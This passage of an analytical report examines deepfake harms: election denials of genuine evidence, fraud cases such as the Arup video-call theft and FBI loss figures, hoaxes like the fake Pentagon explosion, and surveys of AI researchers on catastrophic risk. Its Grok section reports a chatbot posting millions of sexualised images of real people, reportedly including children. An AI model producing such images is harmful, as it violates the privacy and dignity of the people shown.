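At least two other politicians have made similar claims. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two leaked recordings as machine-made, although experts consulted by the news site Rest of World considered one of them authentic. In August 2024 Donald Trump said a picture of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport was AI-generated, but many photographs and videos taken by other people showed the same crowd.

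| Genuine evidence | Who called it fake | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked recording of Ardol, 2023 | Ardol | Almost all commenters sampled rejected the denial |
| Videos of Hemedti alive, 2023 | Supporters of the Sudanese army | 47% of surveyed viewers doubted the footage or were unsure |
| Leaked recording of Thiagarajan, 2023 | Thiagarajan | No measurement of public belief |
| Picture of Harris's crowd, 2024 | Trump | Other footage quickly contradicted the claim |

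Four cases are enough to show that the liar's dividend occurs outside the laboratory, but they are little evidence of how common it is. The election databases mostly record content made with AI, so they would usually not include a false claim that genuine footage is fake. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that such claims worry him more than successful deception. He was warning about the midterms, not describing a case that had occurred.

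People also make honest mistakes. In 2024 a video of the British politician Rachael Maskell calling for continued migration looked like a deepfake because her words did not match her lips. Verdict reports that the speech was real but dated from 2015, and that people were sharing it as new. The clip was a "cheap fake", real footage presented misleadingly, and checking only for AI would not have revealed that it was old.

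### How much the small effects prove

Since 2024, the assumption that campaigns will mostly avoid deepfakes has become much weaker. Deepfakes are no longer rare in American campaigns, and concern for their reputation no longer deters many of the groups that pay for political ads. Wartime fakes have reached very large audiences. But even with far more AI content in circulation, nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election, which somewhat strengthens the case against predictions of imminent electoral disaster.

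Effects of a percentage point or less could easily have escaped notice, because researchers can't rerun an election without the fakes. The midterms offer an imperfect substitute, because television markets often divide similar neighbouring counties. Researchers could compare counties where a heavily promoted AI ad aired with neighbours where it did not, adjusting for how each had voted before. The difference would still include both the effect of AI and the effect of the ad's message, unless some markets had received a conventional version.

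Private messages are even harder to study. Fact-checkers told Mohamed that disinformation spread easily in Sudanese WhatsApp groups, but outsiders cannot see what circulates in those groups. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument about demand for misinformation applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the leading parties are equally able to reach voters. A government that dominates the media might gain more from fakes than either American party did.

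The technology has also improved since the first counts. Ahmed describes tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran from February to August 2026. Most of the popular chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves. By contrast, some AI models scored highly in the Purdue tests of 2025, although the two teams used different material. A voter who asks a chatbot to check a suspicious clip may well get a wrong answer.

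None of this evidence is much help in judging the risk from a fake during a nuclear crisis, which would need to mislead only one leader. Such crises are also too rare for a good record to be reassuring. If five crises passed without a fake causing escalation, the chance of it happening in each one could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

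## Case reports of fraud, sexual abuse and false alarms

The effects of a deepfake are easier to trace outside elections. A theft leaves bank records, and a hoax that stops trains leaves a list of delays. Case reports therefore often show what a deepfake did and which check exposed it. They are weaker evidence of how common such cases are, because police and journalists mostly hear about the ones that caused serious harm.

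### The Arup theft

In January 2024 a finance employee in Hong Kong at Arup, an engineering firm with more than 18,000 staff, received a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer at the company's head office in Britain. The message was about confidential transactions and invited the employee to a video meeting. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but dismissed the doubts.

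The meeting seemed to include the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. In The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, the employee recalls that the "CFO" spent most of the time giving investment instructions and then ended the call in a hurry. There was a good reason to hurry. The fraudsters had recorded the whole thing in advance, using video and speech of the real executive that they found online, so the figures on the screen could not have answered a question. Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, adds that they left on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. (The reply doesn't name Arup, but the date and the sum match.)

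The employee transferred HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transactions, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. All the money was gone by the time the police received a report on January 29 (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The police were still investigating in June.

Phoning London before the first transfer, or asking almost any question during the meeting, would have prevented the theft. Hong Kong's police now advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test the caller's knowledge, and to ring back before sending money. The fraud depended at least as much on the employee's obedience as on a convincing fake. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, calls it "technology-enhanced social engineering" because the thieves never broke into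 any of the firm's systems. Greig later used free software to make a live deepfake of himself, which took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing. Live fakes have improved since, and a fraudster using one today might be able to answer an employee's questions.

Hong Kong's police received only three reports of deepfake fraud between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024, and Arup's loss made up about 98% of the money taken. In the other two cases, a gang used face-swapping to obtain HK$200,000 in loans, and another fake finance chief took nearly HK$4 million from a trading company in a 30-minute meeting. The government reported these cases in reply to a legislator who had cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city. The police had also found 21 deepfake clips of officials and celebrities, most of them promoting investments, but had no reports of anyone losing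 money because of them.

Larger impersonation thefts have happened since. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) reports that criminals posing as a company's chairman on WhatsApp persuaded its chief executive to transfer $36.3 million for a fake acquisition. Typed messages might have been enough, so the case shouldn't be counted as a deepfake without evidence that the criminals faked a voice or face.

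### What the national totals include

The FBI collects reports of online crime from the American public, and in April 2026 it published its first total for crimes involving AI, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Those losses average about $40,000 per complaint and make up about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all online crime.

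Much of the $893 million probably did not involve deepfakes. The FBI counts any complaint that mentions AI, including complaints about chatbot-written emails and invented dating profiles. Investment scams make up $632 million, or 71%. Some of these use fake videos of celebrities and executives, but in others the scammers use AI to hold thousands of slightly different text conversations at once. For AI-assisted frauds on businesses through fake payment requests, the type closest to the Arup case, the FBI recorded just over $30 million in losses in 2025. The Arup theft in Hong Kong was equal to about 85% of that total. "Distress" scams, in which scammers use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble and plead for money, cost victims about $5 million.

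The total may also be too low, because many victims don't report fraud and others never learn that AI was involved. The FBI notes that investment scams as a whole took more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims fail to notice the AI. The figures don't support that conclusion, because criminals ran investment scams on a huge scale before they had chatbots, and the figures don't show how many have switched to using AI. AI also didn't necessarily cause every loss that involved it, since some of these victims would have lost the money to a human with a script.

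The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts AI-enabled fraud much higher, at $6.3 billion in 2025, and all online scams and crimes against Americans at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The group seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by a constant to allow for unreported crime, so its $6.3 billion, like the FBI's $893 million, combines deepfakes with chatbots. The group also assumes that victims of AI fraud are as likely to report it as victims of other online crimes.

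### When adding up changes the verdict

These losses can be compared with the two financial thresholds for a catastrophe: $1 billion from a single incident in the Californian and New York laws, and $100 billion in Saeri and colleagues' rubric.

| Loss | Amount | Compared with $1 billion | Compared with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | $25.6 million | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | $893 million | 89% | 0.9% |
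| Estimated AI-enabled fraud in the US, 2025 | $6.3 billion | 6.3 times | 6.3% |
| Estimated total for all US online scams and crimes, 2025 | $148.2 billion | 148 times | 1.5 times |

About 40 thefts the size of Arup's would add up to $1 billion, and about 4,000 would add up to $100 billion. At one theft a week, reaching those totals would take nine months and 77 years respectively. Under the state laws' single-incident rule, 4,000 separate thefts would still not count as a catastrophe. If legislators dropped that rule and counted a year's losses together, the FBI's figure would fall just below the threshold and the Consumer Federation's well above it.

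Adding up losses makes less difference under the rubric. Both figures for AI-enabled fraud fall in the "severe" band. If the rubric's five-year period allows five years of losses to count together, and the $6.3 billion is right, the total would be about $32 billion with no growth. If losses grew by 26% a year, as the Consumer Federation's estimate for all online crime did in 2025, it would be about $53 billion. Reaching $100 billion would take growth of about 60% a year. Starting from the FBI's $893 million, losses would have to nearly triple every year.

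Growth of 60% is plausible for a new kind of crime, and these figures cover only one country. A worldwide total could reach the catastrophic level by 2030, but it would do so by including many text-only frauds, and criminals would have taken some of the money anyway. On present evidence, deepfake fraud by itself is a severe harm but well short of $100 billion.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X, to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the targets included private individuals, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children.

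Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them, or 41%, showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, but it included men and children. AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

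The campaign group based its estimate of 3 million on a sample of 20,000 images. An AI tool helped to classify them and marked 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the group scaled this up to the 4.6 million images that Grok had made. Sampling error could shift the estimate by only about 1%, but classifier mistakes or a different definition of "sexualised" could shift it much further. The group also didn't look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The number of non-consensual images is therefore lower than 3 million, by an unknown amount.

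The group also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. This figure is less certain, because it implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000, though even the low end is appalling for 11 days on one website. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) nevertheless gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 and describes all of these images as child sexual abuse material. The group counted sexualised images of people who were *likely* children, a category that is probably broader than the legal definition in many countries.

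Public anger and government pressure seem to have stopped most of it. On January 9 xAI, the company that makes Grok, limited the editing of existing images to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that still found explicit AI images on the platform.

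Regulators have been slow, and neither of the two main European investigations has established whether X broke the law. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on January 12. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one problem, that accounts without age checks could sometimes see pornography on X. X has since fixed it, and Ofcom does not consider it directly related to the Grok reports. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because British law did not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user in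 private.

The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had published under EU law and found no mention of Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. These omissions support the civil-society groups that wanted European rules to consider a model's reach, because Grok was built into a large social network where every image had an immediate audience.

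### Why money and deaths measure abuse badly

People whose intimate images circulate without their consent often report anxiety, depression and withdrawal from school, work or social media. Many do not tell the authorities. The FBI says "shame, fear, and confusion" keep victims of sextortion, the use of sexual images for blackmail, from asking for help. A fake image can cause much the same distress as a real one, and the person shown in it may have to search for new copies for years.

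Almost none of this appears in financial data. The FBI's AI total includes 214 complaints about crimes against children, with combined losses of $9,866, or about $46 each. AI-related investment scams cost about $145,000 per complaint. By losses, one investment scam complaint therefore counts as much as about 3,100 complaints about crimes against children, and it would take nearly 22 million complaints about crimes against children to reach $1 billion. Losses from sextortion, with or without AI, also understate the harm to younger victims. Victims over 60 reported losing about $2,400 each and victims under 20 about $115, mainly because teenagers have less money to steal.

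Deaths are no better as a measure. Some victims of sexual blackmail have killed themselves, but most survive, and a count of deaths leaves out what happens to the survivors. It can also be hard to establish how much one image contributed to a suicide. The Grok episode would almost certainly not count under the state laws, because humans requested the images and the laws do not list sexual humiliation among the relevant kinds of conduct. The rubric of Saeri and colleagues suits the episode better because it has separate scales for privacy and malicious content.

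It would be more useful to know how many identifiable people were targeted, how long the images stayed up and whether the victims got help, but none of the three Grok counts measured these things. A count of images is less useful because one woman may appear in 500 of them and an image of an invented person harms nobody directly.

### False alarms and what stopped them

On the morning of May 22, 2023, a picture of black smoke beside what looked like the Pentagon spread on Twitter. One account that shared it had a verification badge and a name suggesting a link to Bloomberg News, and the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the claim of an explosion. American share prices fell by up to about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, apparently before the local fire department announced at 10:27 that there had been no explosion. The building in the image didn't match the Pentagon, and nobody had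 posted a second picture, even though the Pentagon stands beside busy roads in view of thousands of people.

The companies in the S&P 500 were then worth about $35 trillion, so a 0.3% fall was a loss of roughly $100 billion. A single crude picture may therefore have briefly caused a paper loss large enough to meet the rubric's threshold for catastrophe. By lunchtime, hardly anyone had lost money except those who had sold at the bottom. This is a good reason to measure lasting losses, and the state laws' exclusion of share prices looks sensible for the same reason.

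The fake video of President Zelensky surrendering in March 2022 failed for different reasons. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video. The head didn't fit the body well, the voice sounded wrong, and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed copies. Most importantly, Zelensky was alive, free and able to broadcast a reply the same day. A similar fake might do more damage if an attack had cut off the president's communications.

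In the summer of 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The State Department said the attempt failed and warned its diplomats. The FBI had publicly warned in May about people impersonating senior officials. The messages did not arrive during a crisis, so the recipients had time to check them.

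A railway hoax more closely resembled a fake in a military crisis. After a small earthquake shook north-west England in December 2025, a picture, probably AI-generated, appeared online that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. They found nothing wrong, but the hoax delayed 32 trains.

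Network Rail had reason to act if the picture might be real, because a needless inspection does far less harm than running a train over a broken bridge. The real earthquake also made the fake more plausible. A military commander could face a similar choice if a fake followed a real missile test, but military precautions, unlike stopping a train, can alarm the other side.

These four hoaxes did little lasting damage, but that says very little about how often a fake might cause a disaster. Suppose one theory holds that a fake in a serious crisis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping past every check, and another puts the chance at 1 in 20. Four failures in a row are 99.6% likely on the first theory and 81% likely on the second. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally plausible should end up only 55% confident in the safer one. Yet at two crises a year, the second theory implies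 that a fake gets through about once a decade. (Again, the probabilities are invented.)

The calculation gives the evidence more weight than it deserves, because it treats all four cases as serious crises and assumes that nobody has hidden a worse one. Officials who came close to acting on a fake have good reasons to keep quiet. But near misses are also weak evidence for alarm, since a widely seen hoax may never have come close to causing an attack. It would be more informative to record how long each correction took and how long the decision-makers could wait. The Pentagon denial came roughly 20 minutes after the market fell. That was fast enough for investors, but a president deciding whether to launch missiles on warning might have no more than 15 minutes.

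## What surveys of AI researchers show, and whether opinion has moved

Few deepfake incidents have come close enough to disaster to show how likely one is, so people often turn to expert surveys. Researchers consistently worry about AI-made falsehoods, but they are seldom asked whether deepfakes could cause a catastrophe. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI in general vary widely, largely because surveys differ in their questions and respondents. In the best-known survey series that repeats its questions, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

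### Strong concern about deepfakes, and a 5% chance of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, ran its largest survey in October 2023. It invited people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those invited. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Participants rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. AI making it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

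A scale of concern combines how likely a harm seems with how bad it would be, so this result doesn't mean that researchers expect deepfakes to do more damage than engineered viruses. People were already using deepfakes by 2023, so a respondent could be nearly certain that they would do harm, and also think an engineered pandemic unlikely but far worse. The scale also has no level that means "catastrophe".

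Separate questions dealt with extinction. AI Impacts gave different versions to randomly chosen groups:

- The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had a median of 5%.
- The chance of the same outcome within 100 years also had a median of 5%.
- The chance of the same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI had a median of 10%.

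The last result is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning control may have raised estimates by bringing a vivid scenario to mind. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. Because occupations are made up of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out from the question they saw.

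### What researchers write when there is no list

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger survey that let researchers describe their worries in their own words. The team, at University College London, ran the survey from June 20 to July 22, 2024. They analysed replies from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, or 4.3% of the 99,516 invited. The paper's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

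One question offered a list of ways AI could harm people's lives. Researchers most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Members of the British public had chosen the same three in a 2023 survey.

Another question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, up to three per answer, and found that no worry dominated.

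| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Manipulation | 1.9% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

The gap between misinformation and existential risk depends partly on how the team grouped the answers. The team counted answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment separately from existential risk, although many of the people who gave them probably feared something similar. Adding these categories together gives at most 12.0%. Combining misinformation with manipulation, fraud, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling humans from machines gives at most 13.4%. With these broader groupings, the two kinds of worry are about equally common.

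None of the published categories concerns sexual deepfakes. A few researchers may have mentioned them in answers that the team filed under malicious use, but too few to produce a separate category. Even "participation", the lack of public involvement in AI governance, got its own category with 0.1% of answers. The question allowed only one main worry, so the absence of a category is weak evidence that researchers considered sexual deepfakes unimportant. Also, 81% of the respondents were men, and women are the main targets of this abuse.

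Researchers can worry about AI and still favour it. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite Bao, Calice and Brossard's survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% of the public saw both.

### The dispute over wording

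O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the way AI Impacts framed its survey undermines the findings. They say that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, that a single number hides their uncertainty, and that the question leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They also think such surveys have helped give extreme predictions too much prominence.

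The first criticism is largely right. Machine learning research gives people little practice in forecasting the future of civilisation, and Grace and colleagues warn that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly. Answers also differed between versions of the same question, which suggests that the median of 5% is a rough indication of unease rather than a measured probability.

The complaint about alternatives is weaker, because AI Impacts did ask about other harms, and respondents were most concerned about false information. Respondents also disagreed widely. Between 38% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the extinction question.

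The written answers are limited in a different way, because they show how few researchers put extinction first but not how many consider it a serious possibility. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90% chance that it will cause mass unemployment might well write "jobs", and would then count among the 97% who did not name existential risk. The finding that 3.4% named it is therefore compatible with a median estimate of 5%.

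O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks already of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their data can't show whether this is right, because a government may have good reason to prepare for a disaster that few people name as their main worry. The survey does show that researchers' everyday concerns are much broader than the debate about extinction, and that disinformation is prominent among them.

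### The expert panel and "false information"

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues comes closer to the question of deepfakes and catastrophe, because it gives probabilities for several related risks. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm, first assuming no new safeguards and then assuming "pragmatic" ones. If several types of harm were possible, the experts were to use the most severe.

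That instruction makes high answers more likely, because a risk counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any of ten areas of harm. If a risk had a 1.4% chance of reaching that level in each area, and the areas were independent, its overall chance would be about 13%. The areas aren't independent, but the example shows how small probabilities can add up.

False information ranked fifth of the 24 risks by average severity. The experts gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 without new safeguards, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. They gave dangerous capabilities, which ranked first, a 21.5% chance.

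The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, lists "false information" among its main findings. That category covers only inadvertent falsehoods, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice, and not propaganda or deepfakes. Disinformation and fraud, the categories for deliberate deception, ranked lower in average severity, as did "loss of consensus reality", the decay of a shared picture of the world.

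Some experts did not keep to the definition. To justify a high rating for false information, one cited scammers' use of AI and another cited governments that rely on falsehoods to stay in power and stir up war. Both are examples of deliberate deception, so the 12.8% is hard to interpret. It seems to mix chatbot errors with some of the harms the category was meant to exclude.

Assuming pragmatic safeguards, the experts gave false information, loss of consensus reality, disinformation and fraud each a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports a figure of 7% for false information with safeguards. That is within the range, but the same article wrongly names fraud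 as the experts' most common top concern, so the exact figure needs checking against the study's data.

A second question better shows how the experts compared deepfake-related risks with others, because everyone could choose up to three top concerns from the full list. In the severity ratings, a different group of specialists had rated each risk, with 71 claiming expertise in false information and 96 in disinformation.

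| Risk | Share choosing it as a top concern |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Deliberate disinformation and the loss of shared reality scored well above that, while false information was not in the top five. This is stronger evidence of concern about deepfake-related harms than the severity ranking, but it doesn't isolate deepfakes, because the disinformation category includes surveillance and censorship, and propaganda can consist entirely of text.

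The experts also rated how vulnerable different parts of the economy were. They agreed that the information sector, which includes publishing and broadcasting, was highly or extremely vulnerable to disinformation, and that national security was similarly vulnerable to weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. They considered finance highly vulnerable to fraud. These ratings fit the known cases of deepfake fraud, but they don't show how likely the experts thought a deepfake was to mislead a military commander.

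### What the panel's percentages mean

The public summary says that most frameworks for managing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Eighteen risks exceed that level, so this standard would justify drastic action on all of them simultaneously. In a more cautious footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and say that small changes to the definitions of harm could move some risks above or below it.

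The probabilities also can't simply be combined. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If the catastrophes would instead all happen together or not at all, the combined chance would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, about 21%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined estimate, and say the outcomes are probably correlated.

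Some high answers may reflect how experts counted losses. The expert who cited scams treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, which is the study's $100 billion threshold spread over five years. Counted this way, losses that stay below the threshold each year can still add up to a catastrophe by 2030. Other experts may have looked for a single event or a single year above $100 billion. The published definitions allow either interpretation.

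It is even less clear how much harm the experts attributed to AI. One expert, when explaining a high estimate for loss of consensus reality, mentioned the cost of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during COVID-19. Disagreement about facts may have contributed to all of these, but deepfakes and chatbots caused little of the damage. Another expert asked whether to estimate total harm or the difference from a world without AI.

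Vasco Grilo raised the same problem in a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by a member of the research team. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered each risk from every source, with or without AI. If they barely changed, AI might have become associated with old dangers without adding much to them.

Suppose distrust has a 10% chance of contributing to a million deaths in the next five years if nobody makes another deepfake, and an 11% chance if people continue to make them. An expert might reasonably report 11% as the chance of harm "from" loss of shared reality. But a ban that stopped all new deepfakes would lower the risk by only one percentage point, and anyone deciding what to do about deepfakes needs to know that difference.

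Panel members disagreed about the size of the effect. One expert thought the extra harm from AI misinformation was limited because people already know little, follow few sources and absorb falsehoods from mainstream media. This is close to Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that demand for misinformation limits its spread. Another expert thought AI could manipulate "vast swathes of a country" by exploiting people's emotional attachment to chatbots. Averaging their answers would give a moderate probability that neither expert believed.

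The panel may also be more worried than AI experts in general. Nearly all its members had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and many may have entered the field because they were already concerned. Some volunteered through a public form. The team invited 826 experts directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 20% of them took part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

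They report that the panel's answers were broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose enough for an estimate of 12.8% to count as consistent with a forecast of 1.3%, though a government might respond very differently to the two numbers.

### Why the surveys do not form a trend

Other surveys have covered smaller or more specialised groups. In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.) Of those experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

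The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to look for the arguments. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

In February 2026, a survey of 59 specialists in existential risk found a median estimate of 25%. Listing the surveys by date can make it look as if opinion changed dramatically.

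| Survey | Who replied | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Share of written answers naming existential risk as the main worry | 3.4% |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts | Share who think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% |
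| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk, rating only their own areas | Chance that dangerous capabilities cause catastrophic harm by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Existential-risk specialists, February 2026 | 59 specialists | Existential risk from AI | Median 25% |

The fivefold difference between the first and last rows may reflect who was surveyed rather than a growing fear of extinction over the little more than two years between them. People who believe that AI could end humanity are much more likely to specialise in existential risk, so the 59 specialists might have given the same answer in 2023. The panel's 21.5% isn't comparable with either figure, because a disaster that killed one person in every 8,000 would meet the panel's threshold.

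The mix of respondents can change a survey's result even when the question stays the same. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) inevitable were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not consider it inevitable. If 30% of one sample and 80% of another considered it inevitable, the share with this worry would nearly double, from 2.2% to 4.2%, even if nobody had changed their mind.

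Low response rates cause a similar problem. If the researchers who feared extinction most were twice as likely as others to reply to O'Donovan and colleagues, their true share would be about 1.7%, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 6.6%. Inviting nearly 100,000 people doesn't correct this, because a large sample can be as unrepresentative as a small one.

### What repeated questions do show

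AI Impacts asked AI researchers some of the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. But between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner. The date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

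This is reasonable evidence that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the public warnings of 2023 did not greatly raise the typical researcher's estimate of extinction risk. Researchers brought their forecasts of AI progress forward by 13 years but did not become much more pessimistic about its consequences.

An unchanged median doesn't prove that opinion stood still. The median could stay at 5% even if the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance rose from 35% to 45%. The surveys also reached different people each time, and in 2023 AI Impacts drew its sample from six venues instead of two. Because the series ends in 2023, it can't show how researchers responded to the much more capable systems that followed.

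There is less evidence about whether opinion on deepfakes has changed. Worry seems widespread, given the 86% who expressed strong concern in 2023 and the researchers who put disinformation among their top three harms in 2024. But the questions were different, so the results can't show whether worry is growing. All these surveys except the small one of February 2026 came before Grok produced sexualised images on a huge scale, and none covers the American midterms of 2026. The Delphi experts answered the same questions in three rounds, but only over three months and after reading one another's reasons.

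Saeri and colleagues suggest surveying experts repeatedly as AI capabilities change. They could start with the 214 people who completed all three rounds, which would avoid most of the problem of changing samples. They could also ask, for example, how likely it is that a disaster will kill more than a million people by 2035, and how likely that would be if nobody could make a convincing fake recording. The difference between the two answers would show how much risk the experts think deepfakes add. Asking the same people again two years later would show whether they had changed their minds.

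## Where consultants and academic researchers disagree

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, publishes the best-known ranking of global dangers. In January 2024 it ranked misinformation and disinformation first for the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. Some researchers who study media influence thought this was greatly exaggerated, while others defended the concern. Much of the dispute comes from treating the ranking as a measurement of harm, when the Forum had only asked people how severe they expected each risk to be.

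### What the Forum asks, and whom

The ranking appeared in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024*, which drew on a survey of 1,490 people from the Forum's network in September and October 2023. About 48% worked in business, 19% in academia and 12% in government. The academics, like every other group, ranked misinformation first or second, so the disagreement isn't simply between business and universities. The sceptics are mostly people who study media effects.

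Respondents scored each of 34 risks from 1 to 7 for its "likely impact (severity)" over two years and over ten, and the Forum averaged the scores. Unlike the rubric of Saeri and colleagues, the scale doesn't tie any score to a number of deaths or dollars. It is also unclear how much respondents should lower the score for a disaster that probably won't happen. If two people agree that a nuclear war is unlikely but would kill millions, one could reasonably score it 2 and the other 7.

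Another problem is that the definition includes a large effect on public opinion. Respondents were rating persistent false information that spreads widely, "shifting public opinion in a significant way towards distrust in facts and authority". The sceptics question whether false information has such a large effect, but a respondent who thinks it rarely does could still give the outcome described a high score.

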